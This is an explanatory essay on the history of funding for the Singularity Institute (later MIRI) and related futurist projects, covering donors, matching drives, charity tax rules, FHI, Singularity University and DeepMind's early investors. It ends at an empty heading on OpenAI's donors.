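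Thiel and Kurzweil helped the Institute set up the Singularity Summit, a conference first held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The Institute held one every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York. The early Summits were free to attend, and the second cost the Institute $101,577, a large sum for a charity of this size. In 2008 the Institute began charging for tickets and accepting sponsors, and by 2010 the event made a small profit. More than 600 people came that year to hear 22 speakers.

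The Summit was partly a way to meet rich people. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described it as a growing source of funding and credited it with drawing in speakers such as the philosopher David Chalmers, who went on to write about the singularity. Thiel held a separate event for donors in 2010. It is hard to tell how many gifts resulted from the Summits, because enthusiasts who bought tickets might well have donated anyway.

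There is better evidence that cheaper methods brought in money. Yudkowsky set up the discussion site LessWrong in 2009, and the plan called the community around it "a critical source of funding and talent". The Visiting Fellows Program, which brought people to live and work with the staff for a few months, raised almost enough in donations to cover its costs, according to the staff. In 1999 Yudkowsky had hoped to reach millionaires by writing for the publications they read. He later wrote a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry, and at least four of the major donors of 2013 first came across the Institute through it, according to Timelines Wiki.

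In December 2012 the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school that Kurzweil had co-founded. The Institute gave up nearly $300,000 a year in gross income, but its staff no longer had to run a conference on every kind of future technology.

### Why small gifts were worth more than their size

An organisation that relies on donations must normally get at least a third of its support from the public to count as a public charity. The IRS's *Schedule B (Form 990, 990-EZ, or 990-PF)* (2007), a draft form for reporting large gifts, calls this the "33⅓% support test". The charity calculates its public support on another form, the IRS's *Schedule A (Form 990 or 990-EZ)* (2006), using four years of income at the time and five now.

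The test is difficult for a charity like the Institute because of how it treats large gifts. All of a donor's money goes into the total, but it counts as public support only up to 2 percent of that total. A charity with a single donor therefore has public support of 2 percent. If its donors all gave the same amount, it would need 17 to get past a third. A charity that falls short can still qualify with as little as 10 percent if it can show that it is really trying to attract public support. Below 10 percent, it becomes a private foundation, with tighter rules on its dealings with insiders and, usually, smaller tax deductions for its donors.

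(Schedule B has a 2 percent rule of its own, which is easy to confuse with this one. A charity that passes the support test must report any donor whose gifts in a year reach $5,000 or 2 percent of that year's contributions, whichever is greater. That rule is about disclosure and does not affect the charity's status.)

Suppose a charity takes in $2 million over the period. One backer gives $1 million, four others give $150,000 each, and small donors give the remaining $400,000. The cap for each donor is 2 percent of $2 million, or $40,000, so the five large donors count for only $200,000. Adding the $400,000 from small donors makes $600,000 of public support, or 30 percent, which is too low.

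Now suppose the backer offers to match $125,000 of new small gifts, and small donors give the full amount. The total rises to $2.25 million and the cap to $45,000. The five large donors count for $225,000 and the small ones for $525,000, so public support is $750,000, exactly a third of the total. If the backer had given the whole $250,000 alone, the charity would have had the same amount of money but public support of only 28 percent.

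More generally, if small donors give *S* in all and *n* donors are above the cap, the charity passes if its total support is at most *S*/(⅓ − 0.02*n*). With five large donors, the limit is about 4.3 times *S*. Each extra dollar from a small donor then lets the charity accept about $3.29 more from the large ones, so a $10 gift is worth more than $10 to a charity that is close to the limit and has large donors willing to give more.

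The Institute knew this and told its supporters. Its 2004 bulletin linked to a page called "Why Even Small Donations Matter", and by 2011 it was warning donors that it was running short of public support. Selling more Summit tickets would not have solved the problem, because this version of the test leaves out fees a charity charges for its own activities.

### The matching drives of 2010 and 2011

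On 21 December 2010 the Institute opened a month-long fundraising drive in which Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn would match other gifts dollar for dollar, up to $125,000. Evans had given $7,000 in the spring of 2004 and by 2010 ran a mobile software start-up. Tallinn was an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype.

Tallinn gave his reasons in the announcement, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*. He argued that people dominate the planet because they are its most intelligent species, that they will lose this position to machines this century, and that they have only one chance to get the change right. He had found no organisation on his side of the world that took the problem as seriously as the Institute did, so he decided it was "worth following them across 10 time zones". According to the Institute's staff, he had also spent several days going round the Bay Area looking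 for someone who could refute their ideas, and found nobody.

Many people who gave small sums announced them in the comments. A student gave $100, and someone in India gave $500 and said that it really pinched in rupees. One commenter gave $2,700, the entire balance of his bank account, and later added $850. This alarmed some of the others, who debated at length whether it was rational to give away all of one's cash. The donor explained that he also had investments, a secure job and relatives who would help in an emergency. Another commenter's cheque for $13,200 drew very little attention.

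The Institute ran a second $125,000 match that summer, with about twenty backers instead of two. They included Zahra and Cartmell, the large donors of 2007, Evans again, and Luke Nosek, another co-founder of PayPal. Another backer was a forum member who used the name Clippy and pretended to be an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips. When somebody objected that taking Clippy's money was a conflict of interest, Yudkowsky's supporters mostly thought the money was better spent on the Institute than on paperclips.

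A reader asked what the backers would do with their money if nobody else gave. Most of them already supported the Institute, so the Institute would probably have received the money anyway. But a matching drive can still help a charity meet the public support test if it persuades small donors to give more than they otherwise would. Splitting the match among many backers also helps. They put up less than $7,000 each on average, so for those who gave little else, the whole sum would have counted towards the test.

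### Salaries, costs and the need for more money

In February 2011, between the two drives, the Institute's staff described its finances to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, took notes and later published them. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, president Michael Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The fellows' programme cost about $15,000 a month. Most fellows got only room and board, and three people also got $1,500 a month. The staff estimated that the Institute spent about $500,000 a year in total.

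Karnofsky called these figures rough estimates, and the tax returns give higher ones. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives the following totals, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars. Its figures begin in 2010.

| Year | Donations | Fees, mainly from the Summit | Total revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | $915,000 | $645,000 | $440,000 |
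| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | $946,000 | $956,000 | $430,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 | $752,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 | $1,778,000 |

Total revenue also includes $332,000 in 2012 and $366,000 in 2013 from selling assets. Some of this money may have come from the sale of the Summit. After that sale, the Institute's spending fell by almost half and its savings more than doubled, so at the end of 2013 it had enough to last two and a half years at the same rate, compared with less than six months at the end of 2011.

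GiveWell also asked whether much more money would lead to much more work. The staff replied that they had no immediate plans for extra funding, although they were thinking about better premises and might need several million dollars a year once they had the theory and the team to build a friendly AI. The answer was honest, but it came about a month after the end of a fundraising drive in which the Institute had asked people to help it make "a lasting impact on the long-term future of humanity". A donor who had given all their savings might have wanted to know that the Institute had no particular plan for the money.

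By August the Institute had a better answer. It wrote in its strategic plan that an extra $500,000 a year would pay for two more full-time researchers, a summer programme for gifted young mathematicians, large prizes for solving important problems, workshops, and sabbatical visits by professors. Karnofsky was still not convinced that the Institute had the right team or approach, and the criticism he published the next year mattered a good deal to later donors.

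### From building AI to making it safe

Longterm Wiki, following Wikipedia, is roughly right that the Institute started as a project to accelerate AI and turned to the risks of AI in 2005, but the change began earlier and took longer.

The original plan was to build a superhuman mind as quickly as possible, on the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. At some point between 2000 and 2003, according to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky realised that such a mind would not necessarily follow human morality. Speed alone was then no longer a benefit, because the first project to reach the singularity could cause a disaster if its design was wrong.

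By April 2001 the Institute was promoting the idea of friendly AI to other AI projects, and that June Yudkowsky published a long document on how to design one. But the Institute still meant to build a friendly AI itself. On its early tax returns it gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

By 2004 the two aims were in tension. Emerson included a passage in the bulletin advising anyone who wanted to accelerate the singularity to accelerate AI, and anyone who wanted to protect it to make sure that AI was friendly. The same issue described a planned software project to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, but the Institute would not start it until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. The AI's design was supposedly close to completion, but the theory of friendliness still needed a great deal of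 work. In practice this policy postponed the project indefinitely, since nobody has produced such a proof.

The Institute was slow to update its official mission. In 2007 it changed the mission to developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI, and in 2010 it added improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. The Institute had once planned to create a whole industry around open-source AI tools, but by February 2011 its staff were telling Karnofsky that they hesitated to publish or sell anything of general use in building AGI, because it might help someone else build a dangerous one first.

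Even then, the Institute had not given up on building an AI. When it revised its mission again in 2013, it listed research, raising awareness and giving advice, and added that it would "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". The new name fitted this programme better than the old one and avoided confusion with Singularity University, which had just taken over the Summit.

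### Why Thiel stopped

Thiel described the change in a talk at the Oxford Union in January 2023. He recalled that when he first got involved, about twenty years earlier, the mood was still broadly utopian. People recognised that a computer as smart as a human being would be dangerous, and thought they would have to work very hard to make sure it was friendly. By about 2015, he said, the group had gone from transhumanists to Luddites. They no longer seemed to him to be working very hard on AI, and had become much more pessimistic about how it would turn out.

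The Institute was open about its interest in safety, so Thiel is unlikely to have thought he was paying simply for faster AI. *Reason* magazine's interview with him, *'Technology Is at the Center'*, introduced the Institute as an organisation that took superhuman AI for granted and wanted above all to make sure it would be friendly. In a statement for the Institute's fundraising, Thiel himself said he wanted research on how to make AI "friendly to humans rather than hostile".

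His complaint makes more sense as one about confidence. Thiel had backed people who thought the problem was dangerous but solvable by a small, talented team. If they came to believe that they probably couldn't solve it, the investment no longer offered the leverage he had wanted, and their warnings might discourage others from building things. The journalist Keach Hagey (2025) presents it as ironic that Thiel's support for Yudkowsky inadvertently helped spread apocalyptic ideas about AI.

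A donor can't reliably judge an organisation that studies a danger by whether it stays hopeful, though. If the research shows that the danger is worse than anyone thought, the researchers ought to become more pessimistic, and that isn't evidence that they have stopped working. This doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky's pessimism was justified. A donor could fairly make Thiel's other criticism, that the researchers had stopped working hard on AI, but by 2015 MIRI was openly a centre for mathematical research on safety and held a series of technical workshops that year.

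Thiel also put money into at least one other venture from the same circle. When Vassar left the Institute in 2012 to co-found MetaMed, a company that researched the medical problems of wealthy clients, Thiel provided $500,000. By 2015 MIRI could operate without his money. It took in about $1.66 million that year, slightly more than Thiel gave it in total.

### Who has paid for MIRI since 2013

Cryptocurrency and effective altruism, a movement that looks for where donations do the most good, replaced Thiel as MIRI's main sources of money. These figures from ProPublica, in millions of dollars, cover the years after the name change.

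| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |

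The first big cryptocurrency gift came around January 2014, when Jed McCaleb, who had helped create the Ripple payment network, donated $500,000 worth of its currency. In December 2017, near the top of a cryptocurrency boom, Vitalik Buterin gave $763,970 in Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network he had co-founded, to MIRI's fundraising drive. The drive raised more than $2.5 million from over 300 donors, with about 30 percent coming from Buterin.

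The largest institutional donor was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that worked with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It first gave $500,000 in August 2016, though it said it disagreed with some of MIRI's technical approach. Later grants included $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, $2.1 million over two years in 2019 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. By July 2022 its grants totaled more than $14.7 million, about nine times what Thiel had given. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money, had given nearly $900,000.

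In 2021, MIRI received $25.8 million in donations, more than in the ten years from 2010 to 2019 combined. Much of it came from Buterin and an anonymous investor in Ethereum. The total was on the scale Yudkowsky had once hoped for, though well short of the $100 million with which he had expected to reach the singularity. By then AI companies with far more money were building increasingly capable systems, and MIRI did not spend the donations trying to catch up with them.

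MIRI has relied largely on that year's gifts ever since. Between 2022 and 2024 it took in $5.3 million and spent $18.7 million. In 2024 it received $595,907 in donations, less than the $619,340 it earned on its investments. At that rate its reserves would have lasted about three more years. MIRI paid Yudkowsky $599,970 in 2024, up from a salary of $80,000 in early 2011.

MIRI's work has changed again. In 2023 Yudkowsky began to campaign publicly for a halt to the development of advanced AI, and in 2024 MIRI set up a team to work on how governments might control it. The charity now uses donations to try to delay the singularity, which in 2001 it was trying to bring about as soon as possible.

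In November 2024 MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* named ten donors who had each given at least $500,000, with Thiel's foundation fourth and Tallinn seventh. By August 2026 MIRI had added Richard Schwall, who backed the 2011 summer match, and an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2026. The investor was now fourth and Tallinn fifth, both ahead of Thiel. MIRI does not say how it orders the list, but if the largest donors come first, the investor gave more than $1.6 million in 2026, and Tallinn has added a good deal to his total since late 2024. Evans, who provided three quarters of the Institute's donations in the spring of 2004, was still on the list, in eleventh place.

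## Which other futurist projects did wealthy donors back?

On 7 December 2010 Peter Thiel tried to get other rich people to support the Singularity Institute and seven other futurist groups. He invited a few hundred guests to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, where each group presented its plans. The groups included a school, a prize foundation and a society with paying members. Among other patrons, James Martin, who had made his money in computing, paid for an institute at Oxford University, and Dmitry Itskov, a Russian internet publisher, started his own programme to make people immortal.

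### Breakthrough Philanthropy

Thiel called the evening "Breakthrough Philanthropy". BusinessWeek reported that the guests heard pitches of about five minutes each. Besides the Singularity Institute, the groups that pitched were the Foresight Institute (nanotechnology), Humanity+ (transhumanism), the SENS Foundation (ageing), the Seasteading Institute (self-governing cities at sea), the Santa Fe Institute (complex systems), Singularity University and the X Prize Foundation.

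Thiel's foundation promised to match whatever the guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each of the eight groups, or $8,000 per guest in total. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* gives a guess of 200 guests, which would limit the match to $1.6 million, or $200,000 per group. The Santa Fe Institute put the audience at about 300, which would raise the total limit to $2.4 million.

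Nobody seems to have published how much the evening raised. The only large gift linked to it came from Jason Hope, an Arizona businessman who gave $500,000 to SENS. That link is doubtful, because *$500,000 for the SENS Foundation from the Breakthrough Philanthropy Meeting*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, credits the event in its title but says that long networking behind the scenes was the likelier cause. Thiel's match would have added at most $1,000 to Hope's gift.

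With such a low limit, the match gave a rich guest little reason to donate. If someone gave $8,000 to a single group, Thiel added only $1,000, but he added $8,000 if they split it equally among all eight. The terms suited the public support test that the Singularity Institute was struggling with, whether or not Thiel had that in mind.

The guests included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Yelp's chief executive Jeremy Stoppelman and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, according to China Daily's *Facebook, PayPal tycoon embraces sci-fi future* (2010). Moskovitz's money reached MIRI, the Singularity Institute's successor, only six years later, through effective altruism. An attendee quoted by Fight Aging! was surprised that many of the other guests already had ties to at least one of the groups. Those guests probably learned little from the pitches.

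One newcomer arrived sceptical but found the presentations much more effective than expected, according to the guest's blog post for the technology nonprofit Benetech, *Breakthrough Philanthropy*. The guest wrote that only the Singularity Institute's presentation "didn't work at all for me".

### Thiel's case for weird charities

In his closing remarks Thiel distinguished "extensive" technologies, which copy something that already works, from "intensive" ones, which make the best existing things dramatically better. He thought traditional philanthropy was mostly extensive, since it tends to deliver established solutions to more people. The Gates Foundation's spending on basic health care for the poor is an example. Thiel wanted donors to fund intensive work too, and warned them that anything nobody had done before would seem weird.

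*Peter Thiel disagrees with you* (Parloff, 2014) explains that Thiel later built a book around the same distinction. In the book's terms, going from one typewriter to 100 is horizontal progress, while going from a typewriter to a word processor is vertical progress.

The guest from Benetech explained that, for a donor, this meant most grants would fail, but one revolutionary success could justify them all. For example, a donor who makes eight equal grants, each with a one-in-eight chance of working, should expect about one success. The grants are justified if that success is worth more than all eight cost.

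Venture capitalists reason much the same way, but they find out sooner when they are wrong. A start-up that can't sell anything usually runs out of money within a few years. A charity with a distant goal can keep raising money as long as donors believe in it, and the guest admitted that it might take "a decade or two or three" to know the result. Thiel said that people should work on these things even if they took centuries. His remark about weirdness doesn't help a donor choose either, because most weird ideas are not revolutionary, even if every revolutionary idea looks weird at first.

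The Thiel Foundation's own programmes moved towards projects with quicker results. By 2014 it was giving away $13 million to $15 million a year, Parloff reports. Over two years its Breakout Labs programme had donated to 19 start-ups whose technology was too speculative for ordinary investors or even government grants. One of them, Modern Meadow, received $350,000 to grow leather and meat from animal cells, and in June 2014 it attracted venture capital. Foundations very rarely donate to companies, but doing so gave Thiel a test that the futurist charities lacked, because the foundation would learn fairly soon if a start-up couldn't persuade investors after its grant.

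The foundation's best-known programme offered 20 people under 20 $100,000 each to leave college and start companies. That came to $2 million a year, more than the reporter's estimate of what the San Francisco evening could cost Thiel. The economist Larry Summers called it "the single most misdirected philanthropy in this decade". The investor Marc Andreessen thought the fuss was absurd because the scheme took only 20 people a year.

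Thiel's interest in at least one of the eight groups had faded by then. He had co-founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008, but he spoke of it to Parloff almost in the past tense and said that floating cities were "quite hard to do, both technologically and culturally". *The Thiel Foundation*, a Stanford business school case (Arrillaga-Andreessen, 2017), includes none of the eight groups among the foundation's three main ventures: Breakout Labs, the fellowships and Imitatio, which promotes the ideas of the philosopher René Girard.

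### James Martin and the Future of Humanity Institute

In 2005 James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded to study humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers to them. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom had belonged to the Extropians email list, but he also worked at Oxford, which made it much easier to reach wealthy donors. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by Ough, reports an institute legend that Bostrom happened to sit next to Martin at one of the university's dinners for its biggest donors.

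FHI cost little compared with Martin's gift. The researcher Anders Sandberg, another former Extropian, writes in the institute's last report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that the school Martin endowed gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. Up to 2016, the school supplied about 60 percent of FHI's funding, and private donors and the insurer Amlin supplied about 20 percent each.

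A donor who gives through a university gets an institution that should outlast both the donor and the first researchers, with established academics to vet the people it hires. Martin also got his name on the school, and the university's reputation helped him raise money from others. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, he offered to match $50 million of new gifts for research on global problems. The Oxford Martin School announced that thirty donors had taken up the whole sum within a year, bringing the total to $100 million. The donors included companies and research bodies, and the topics were much more respectable than most of those in Thiel's programme.

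FHI's researchers got academic standing, which the Singularity Institute never had. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee, and several colleagues gave evidence to the British parliament. In return they had to satisfy the university. In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Sandberg quotes a complaint from the time that this work might put off private donors by making the institute look unfocused. Amlin's money came with research on risk in the insurance business, which FHI eventually handed to others.

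FHI's problems with Oxford continued even when it had more money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, more than five times what the Martin School had provided, but much of that went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy limited hiring. From 2020 the faculty froze both hiring and fundraising. FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could use one small grant that the university had already approved, and they joked that this number was a unit called "the Oxford". At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this was badly received.

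The faculty had grievances too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians in 1996 became public, and he repudiated it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and concluded that August that he was not a racist.

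Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. Bostrom said that the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part. Most of the staff had left by then. The largest team left in 2021, partly to escape the faculty's rules, and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Toby Ord, one of FHI's best-known senior researchers, moved to the Oxford Martin School, the larger of Martin's two creations, which remained open.

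FHI's first grant, from Martin, was meant to last three years, and the institute lasted nineteen. But a donor to a university institute gives the money to the university, which can refuse to spend it. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

### Singularity University

Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, chairman of the X Prize Foundation, founded Singularity University in 2008 at a NASA research park in Silicon Valley. It offers no degrees. In its first years it charged about $25,000 for a summer programme on fast-changing technologies and sold shorter courses to executives. Google was an early sponsor and later paid $1.5 million a year so that students could attend the summer programme free.

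A school gives its sponsors contact with ambitious students and a first look at their companies well before any singularity arrives. Sponsors don't have to accept the theory behind the school. The guest from Benetech doubted Kurzweil's timetable but thought young people excited by it might still invent useful things. A venture capitalist at the event compared this to a Jesuit education, which can benefit people who never become Jesuits.

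Singularity University also collects fees from its customers, so it depends less on donors than a research charity does, but it risks teaching whatever customers will pay for. It became a for-profit company in the early 2010s, around the time it bought the Singularity Summit, and then made most of its money by selling courses and events to businesses. Although it kept its name, its later work is hard to see as research on the singularity.

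### Humanity+ and Foresight

A membership society is the cheapest kind of project to support, because enthusiasts would do much of the work anyway. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded Humanity+ in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association. It has stayed small, so a gift that would hardly matter to a university could matter a great deal to it, such as the $20,000 that Jeffrey Epstein's foundation gave in 2011. Ben Goertzel presented his own AGI project, for which he wanted $25 million, at Thiel's evening.

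Donors to a society like this mostly pay for introductions, whose results are hard to trace. The Foresight Institute points to a meeting on computer security at its California office, where somebody coined the phrase "open source". It also says it supported Nobel laureates "decades before their acclaim". It gave its Feynman Prize to the biochemist David Baker in 2004, twenty years before his Nobel Prize, and to the chemist Fraser Stoddart in 2007, nine years before his. Those awards show good judgement, but both men were already accomplished scientists, and the prize can have paid for very little of their work.

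Foresight turned forty in 2026 and is more active than most of its contemporaries. It runs conferences, fellowships, prizes and more than 40 online seminars a year. It also gives grants, many for projects that use AI to advance science and safety, and it planned to open hubs for such work in San Francisco and Berlin in early 2026. Because it wasn't tied to a single project, Foresight could change subject when nanotechnology, its original one, disappointed. It asks the public for donations on its home page but doesn't name its main donors there.

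### Prizes for AI

Edward Fredkin had offered prizes for computer chess and theorem proving, and two other men offered prizes aimed at intelligence more generally. In 1990 the American businessman Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that judges could not tell from a person. An annual contest awarded a few thousand dollars to the most humanlike entry. Many AI researchers disliked it because entrants did best with tricks, such as changing the subject or making typing errors. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to stop.

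Nobody won the $100,000. Loebner died in 2016 and the last contest was in 2019, a few years before the public got chatbots that would easily have beaten every past entrant. The prize gave Loebner a great deal of publicity for the money but did much less for the field, because it rewarded fooling a judge for a few minutes, and pursuing that goal turned out not to be a useful step towards the machines that can now do it.

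The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who supervised Shane Legg's doctorate, chose a better target in 2006. He offered €50,000 of his own money, later raised to €500,000, for compressing a sample of Wikipedia into as small a file as possible. The idea is that a program that can predict the next piece of text doesn't need to store it, and that predicting text well takes understanding. The sample is now one gigabyte. If the previous record is *L* bytes and a new entry is *S* bytes, the winner gets €500,000 × (1 − *S*/*L*). An improvement of 1 percent, the smallest that qualifies, earns €5,000.

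Hutter was right that prediction mattered, since developers train today's language models to predict text. But the prize winners have not been models of that kind. The rules count the program's size and limit the hardware, which excludes large models, and a few thousand euros would not have paid to train one anyway.

The X Prize Foundation offered bigger sums. Its first prize, $10 million for a private spacecraft, went in 2004 to a team whose backer, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had spent more than twice that. The sponsors had drawn in more money than they paid out. The foundation also offered $10 million for cheap and accurate genome sequencing, one of the goals presented at Thiel's evening. It cancelled that prize in 2013 because commercial sequencing had improved so quickly without it. As with Fredkin's prizes, competitors had to fund their own work.

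### SENS and the donor's own life

People who give to research on ageing may hope to benefit personally. The SENS Foundation worked on treatments to repair the damage that builds up in the body with age, following the ideas of Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist who had turned to gerontology. In 2014 he still thought that the first person to live to 1,000 was probably already alive. In 2006 Thiel pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, the charity from which SENS later split off. That was more than twice what he gave the Singularity Institute in total.

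Thiel told the agency reporter in 2010 that he would like to think he'd support such work even if he had no chance of benefiting from it. Perhaps he would, but the hope of a longer life must help a charity raise money from people who can already buy almost anything else. A donor aged 43, as Thiel was then, also needs results within about forty years to benefit from them, so research that would take a century will seem less urgent to him than to someone who cared equally about everyone.

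De Grey himself was SENS's most generous supporter in its early years, giving about $13 million of his inheritance from his mother. SENS dismissed him in 2021, but a recent windfall from cryptocurrency holders kept it going. In 2024 it merged with another longevity charity to form the Lifespan Research Institute. By then the large sums for research on ageing came from investors. One company, Altos Labs, launched in 2022 with $3 billion.

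### Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative

In February 2011, at about 30, Itskov founded his own organisation, the 2045 Initiative, to move human minds into artificial bodies, which he called avatars. He had made a fortune from Russian online newspapers, games and publishing. The article quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Neurotechnology and the 2045 Initiative* (2013) says he was a multimillionaire but not yet a billionaire, though the press often called him one.

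*Russian tycoon wants to move mind to machine* (Svensson, 2013) lists four deadlines that Itskov set. By 2020 people would control robots with their brains. By 2025 surgeons would be able to transplant a living brain into a robot body, and by 2035 people could move their minds into a computer. By 2045 artificial brains would control hologram-like bodies. The geneticist George Church, who spoke at one of Itskov's conferences, complained that too many of the steps were unconnected for the plan to be a real road map.

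In 2012 Itskov wrote to all 1,226 billionaires on the *Forbes* list, urging them to fund research on "cybernetic immortality and the artificial body", which he said could free them, and most other people, from disease and death. None of them publicly gave anything, according to Digital Trends, and the letter made the project look like immortality for the rich. The difficulty of reaching wealthy people, which Yudkowsky had blamed for this kind of silence, can't have been the whole problem, because Itskov was rich himself and his letter was in the news.

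The next year he tried to attract investors. He told reporters he had been naive to think people would join once they saw the idea was possible. *How would you like to invest in immortality?* (Dillow, 2013) describes the new company he planned. It would put all its profits back into research for its first ten years and then pay its investors, who would also be first in line for artificial bodies in the 2040s. The offer was odd, because investors who wanted a body had to wait about thirty years and would get nothing if the science failed, while those who only wanted money could find plenty of companies that would pay sooner.

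It also strengthened the impression of elitism. Itskov answered that mass production would make avatars cheap, and that charities which now feed and heal the poor would give them bodies instead.

*Salvation, through avatars* (Segal, 2013) reports that Itskov had spent about $3 million of his own money by June 2013. That was more than the Martin School gave FHI between 2006 and 2012, but Itskov spent much of it on promotion. He held a congress in Russia and then another at Lincoln Center in New York, where the speakers included Kurzweil and Diamandis. A Vice reporter also saw James Martin there. Itskov commissioned a robotic copy of his own head with 36 motors, when most robotic heads had 20. He wanted governments and the United Nations to take up the cause, but the scientists thought his dates were unrealistic, and Diamandis told the congress that no existing government could keep up with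 the pace of change.

A patron who runs the programme has complete control over it. The scientists who take part get publicity and perhaps a commission, but they have no institution to fall back on if the patron loses interest or runs short of money. *How Long Is Immortality?*, a later blog post from the Center for Genetics and Society, described the results since the New York congress as "pretty much bupkis". The programme's website claimed 33,816 members but did not mention a third congress.

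The Independent reported in 2016 that Itskov was still "100 per cent confident" that people would be able to live forever within thirty years. Paralysed patients can move robotic arms through brain implants, but some could already do that in 2013, and nobody sells the avatars he promised for 2020. His 2025 deadline for transplanting a brain into a robot has also passed, and his next deadline is 2035.

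## How did gifts for AI research turn into stakes in AI companies?

Two of the Singularity Institute's donors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, also invested in DeepMind, a company that meant to build AGI and that Google bought in 2014. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, but it set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because its founders no longer thought donations could pay for AGI. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, sold shares from the start, and some of its first investors were also donors to AI safety.

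### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, a London neuroscientist who had once run a video game studio, wanted Thiel's money in particular. Thiel funded the Singularity Summit, so Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak there, as Hodson recounts in *DeepMind and Google*. He got one in August 2010. In his talk, he proposed building AGI by using the brain's general methods of processing information, without copying its wiring. He gave the talk mostly to get a minute with Thiel.

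Hassabis had also prepared for his minute with Thiel. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, he remarked that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. According to Business Insider, Thiel was impressed enough to meet Hassabis and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million, or £1.4 million, of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

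That was more than the roughly $1.6 million Thiel gave the Singularity Institute in total. He had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long, since the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. A company trying to build AGI addressed that fear better than a charity that was becoming wary of anyone building it. Thiel accepted the company's aim, although Yudkowsky had rejected venture capital in 1999 partly because he doubted that any investor would accept such an aim.

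Tallinn invested later and for different reasons. According to a comment evidently by him under the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he missed the first round, but his fund invested in the next two and ended up with about 1 percent of DeepMind. He also sat on its board. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* explains that he invested in AI companies because he thought the technology was a threat and hoped to steer it. Elon Musk was another early investor (Fortune, 2020). He has said that he wanted to keep an eye on AI and wasn't looking for a return.

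Google paid about $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014. Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* lists shareholdings from company filings. Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, had about 4.5 million of the 16.4 million shares, or 27 percent, and Hassabis had 21 percent. At the sale price, the firm's stake was worth about $164 million, though some of that belonged to its other investors. Tallinn's 1 percent would have been worth about $6 million.

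The investors made a lot of money, but their shares gave them no lasting influence. Hassabis didn't have to sell. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games, but Google could offer far more money and computing power. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating protections, including an agreement that would put any AGI under the control of an ethics board, on which all three founders reportedly sat. Because the investors had sold their shares, any safeguards depended on the founders and Google.

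The sale also showed how expensive this kind of research was becoming. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017. It lost £282 million that year, about 140 times what it had first raised from Thiel and others.

### OpenAI's donors

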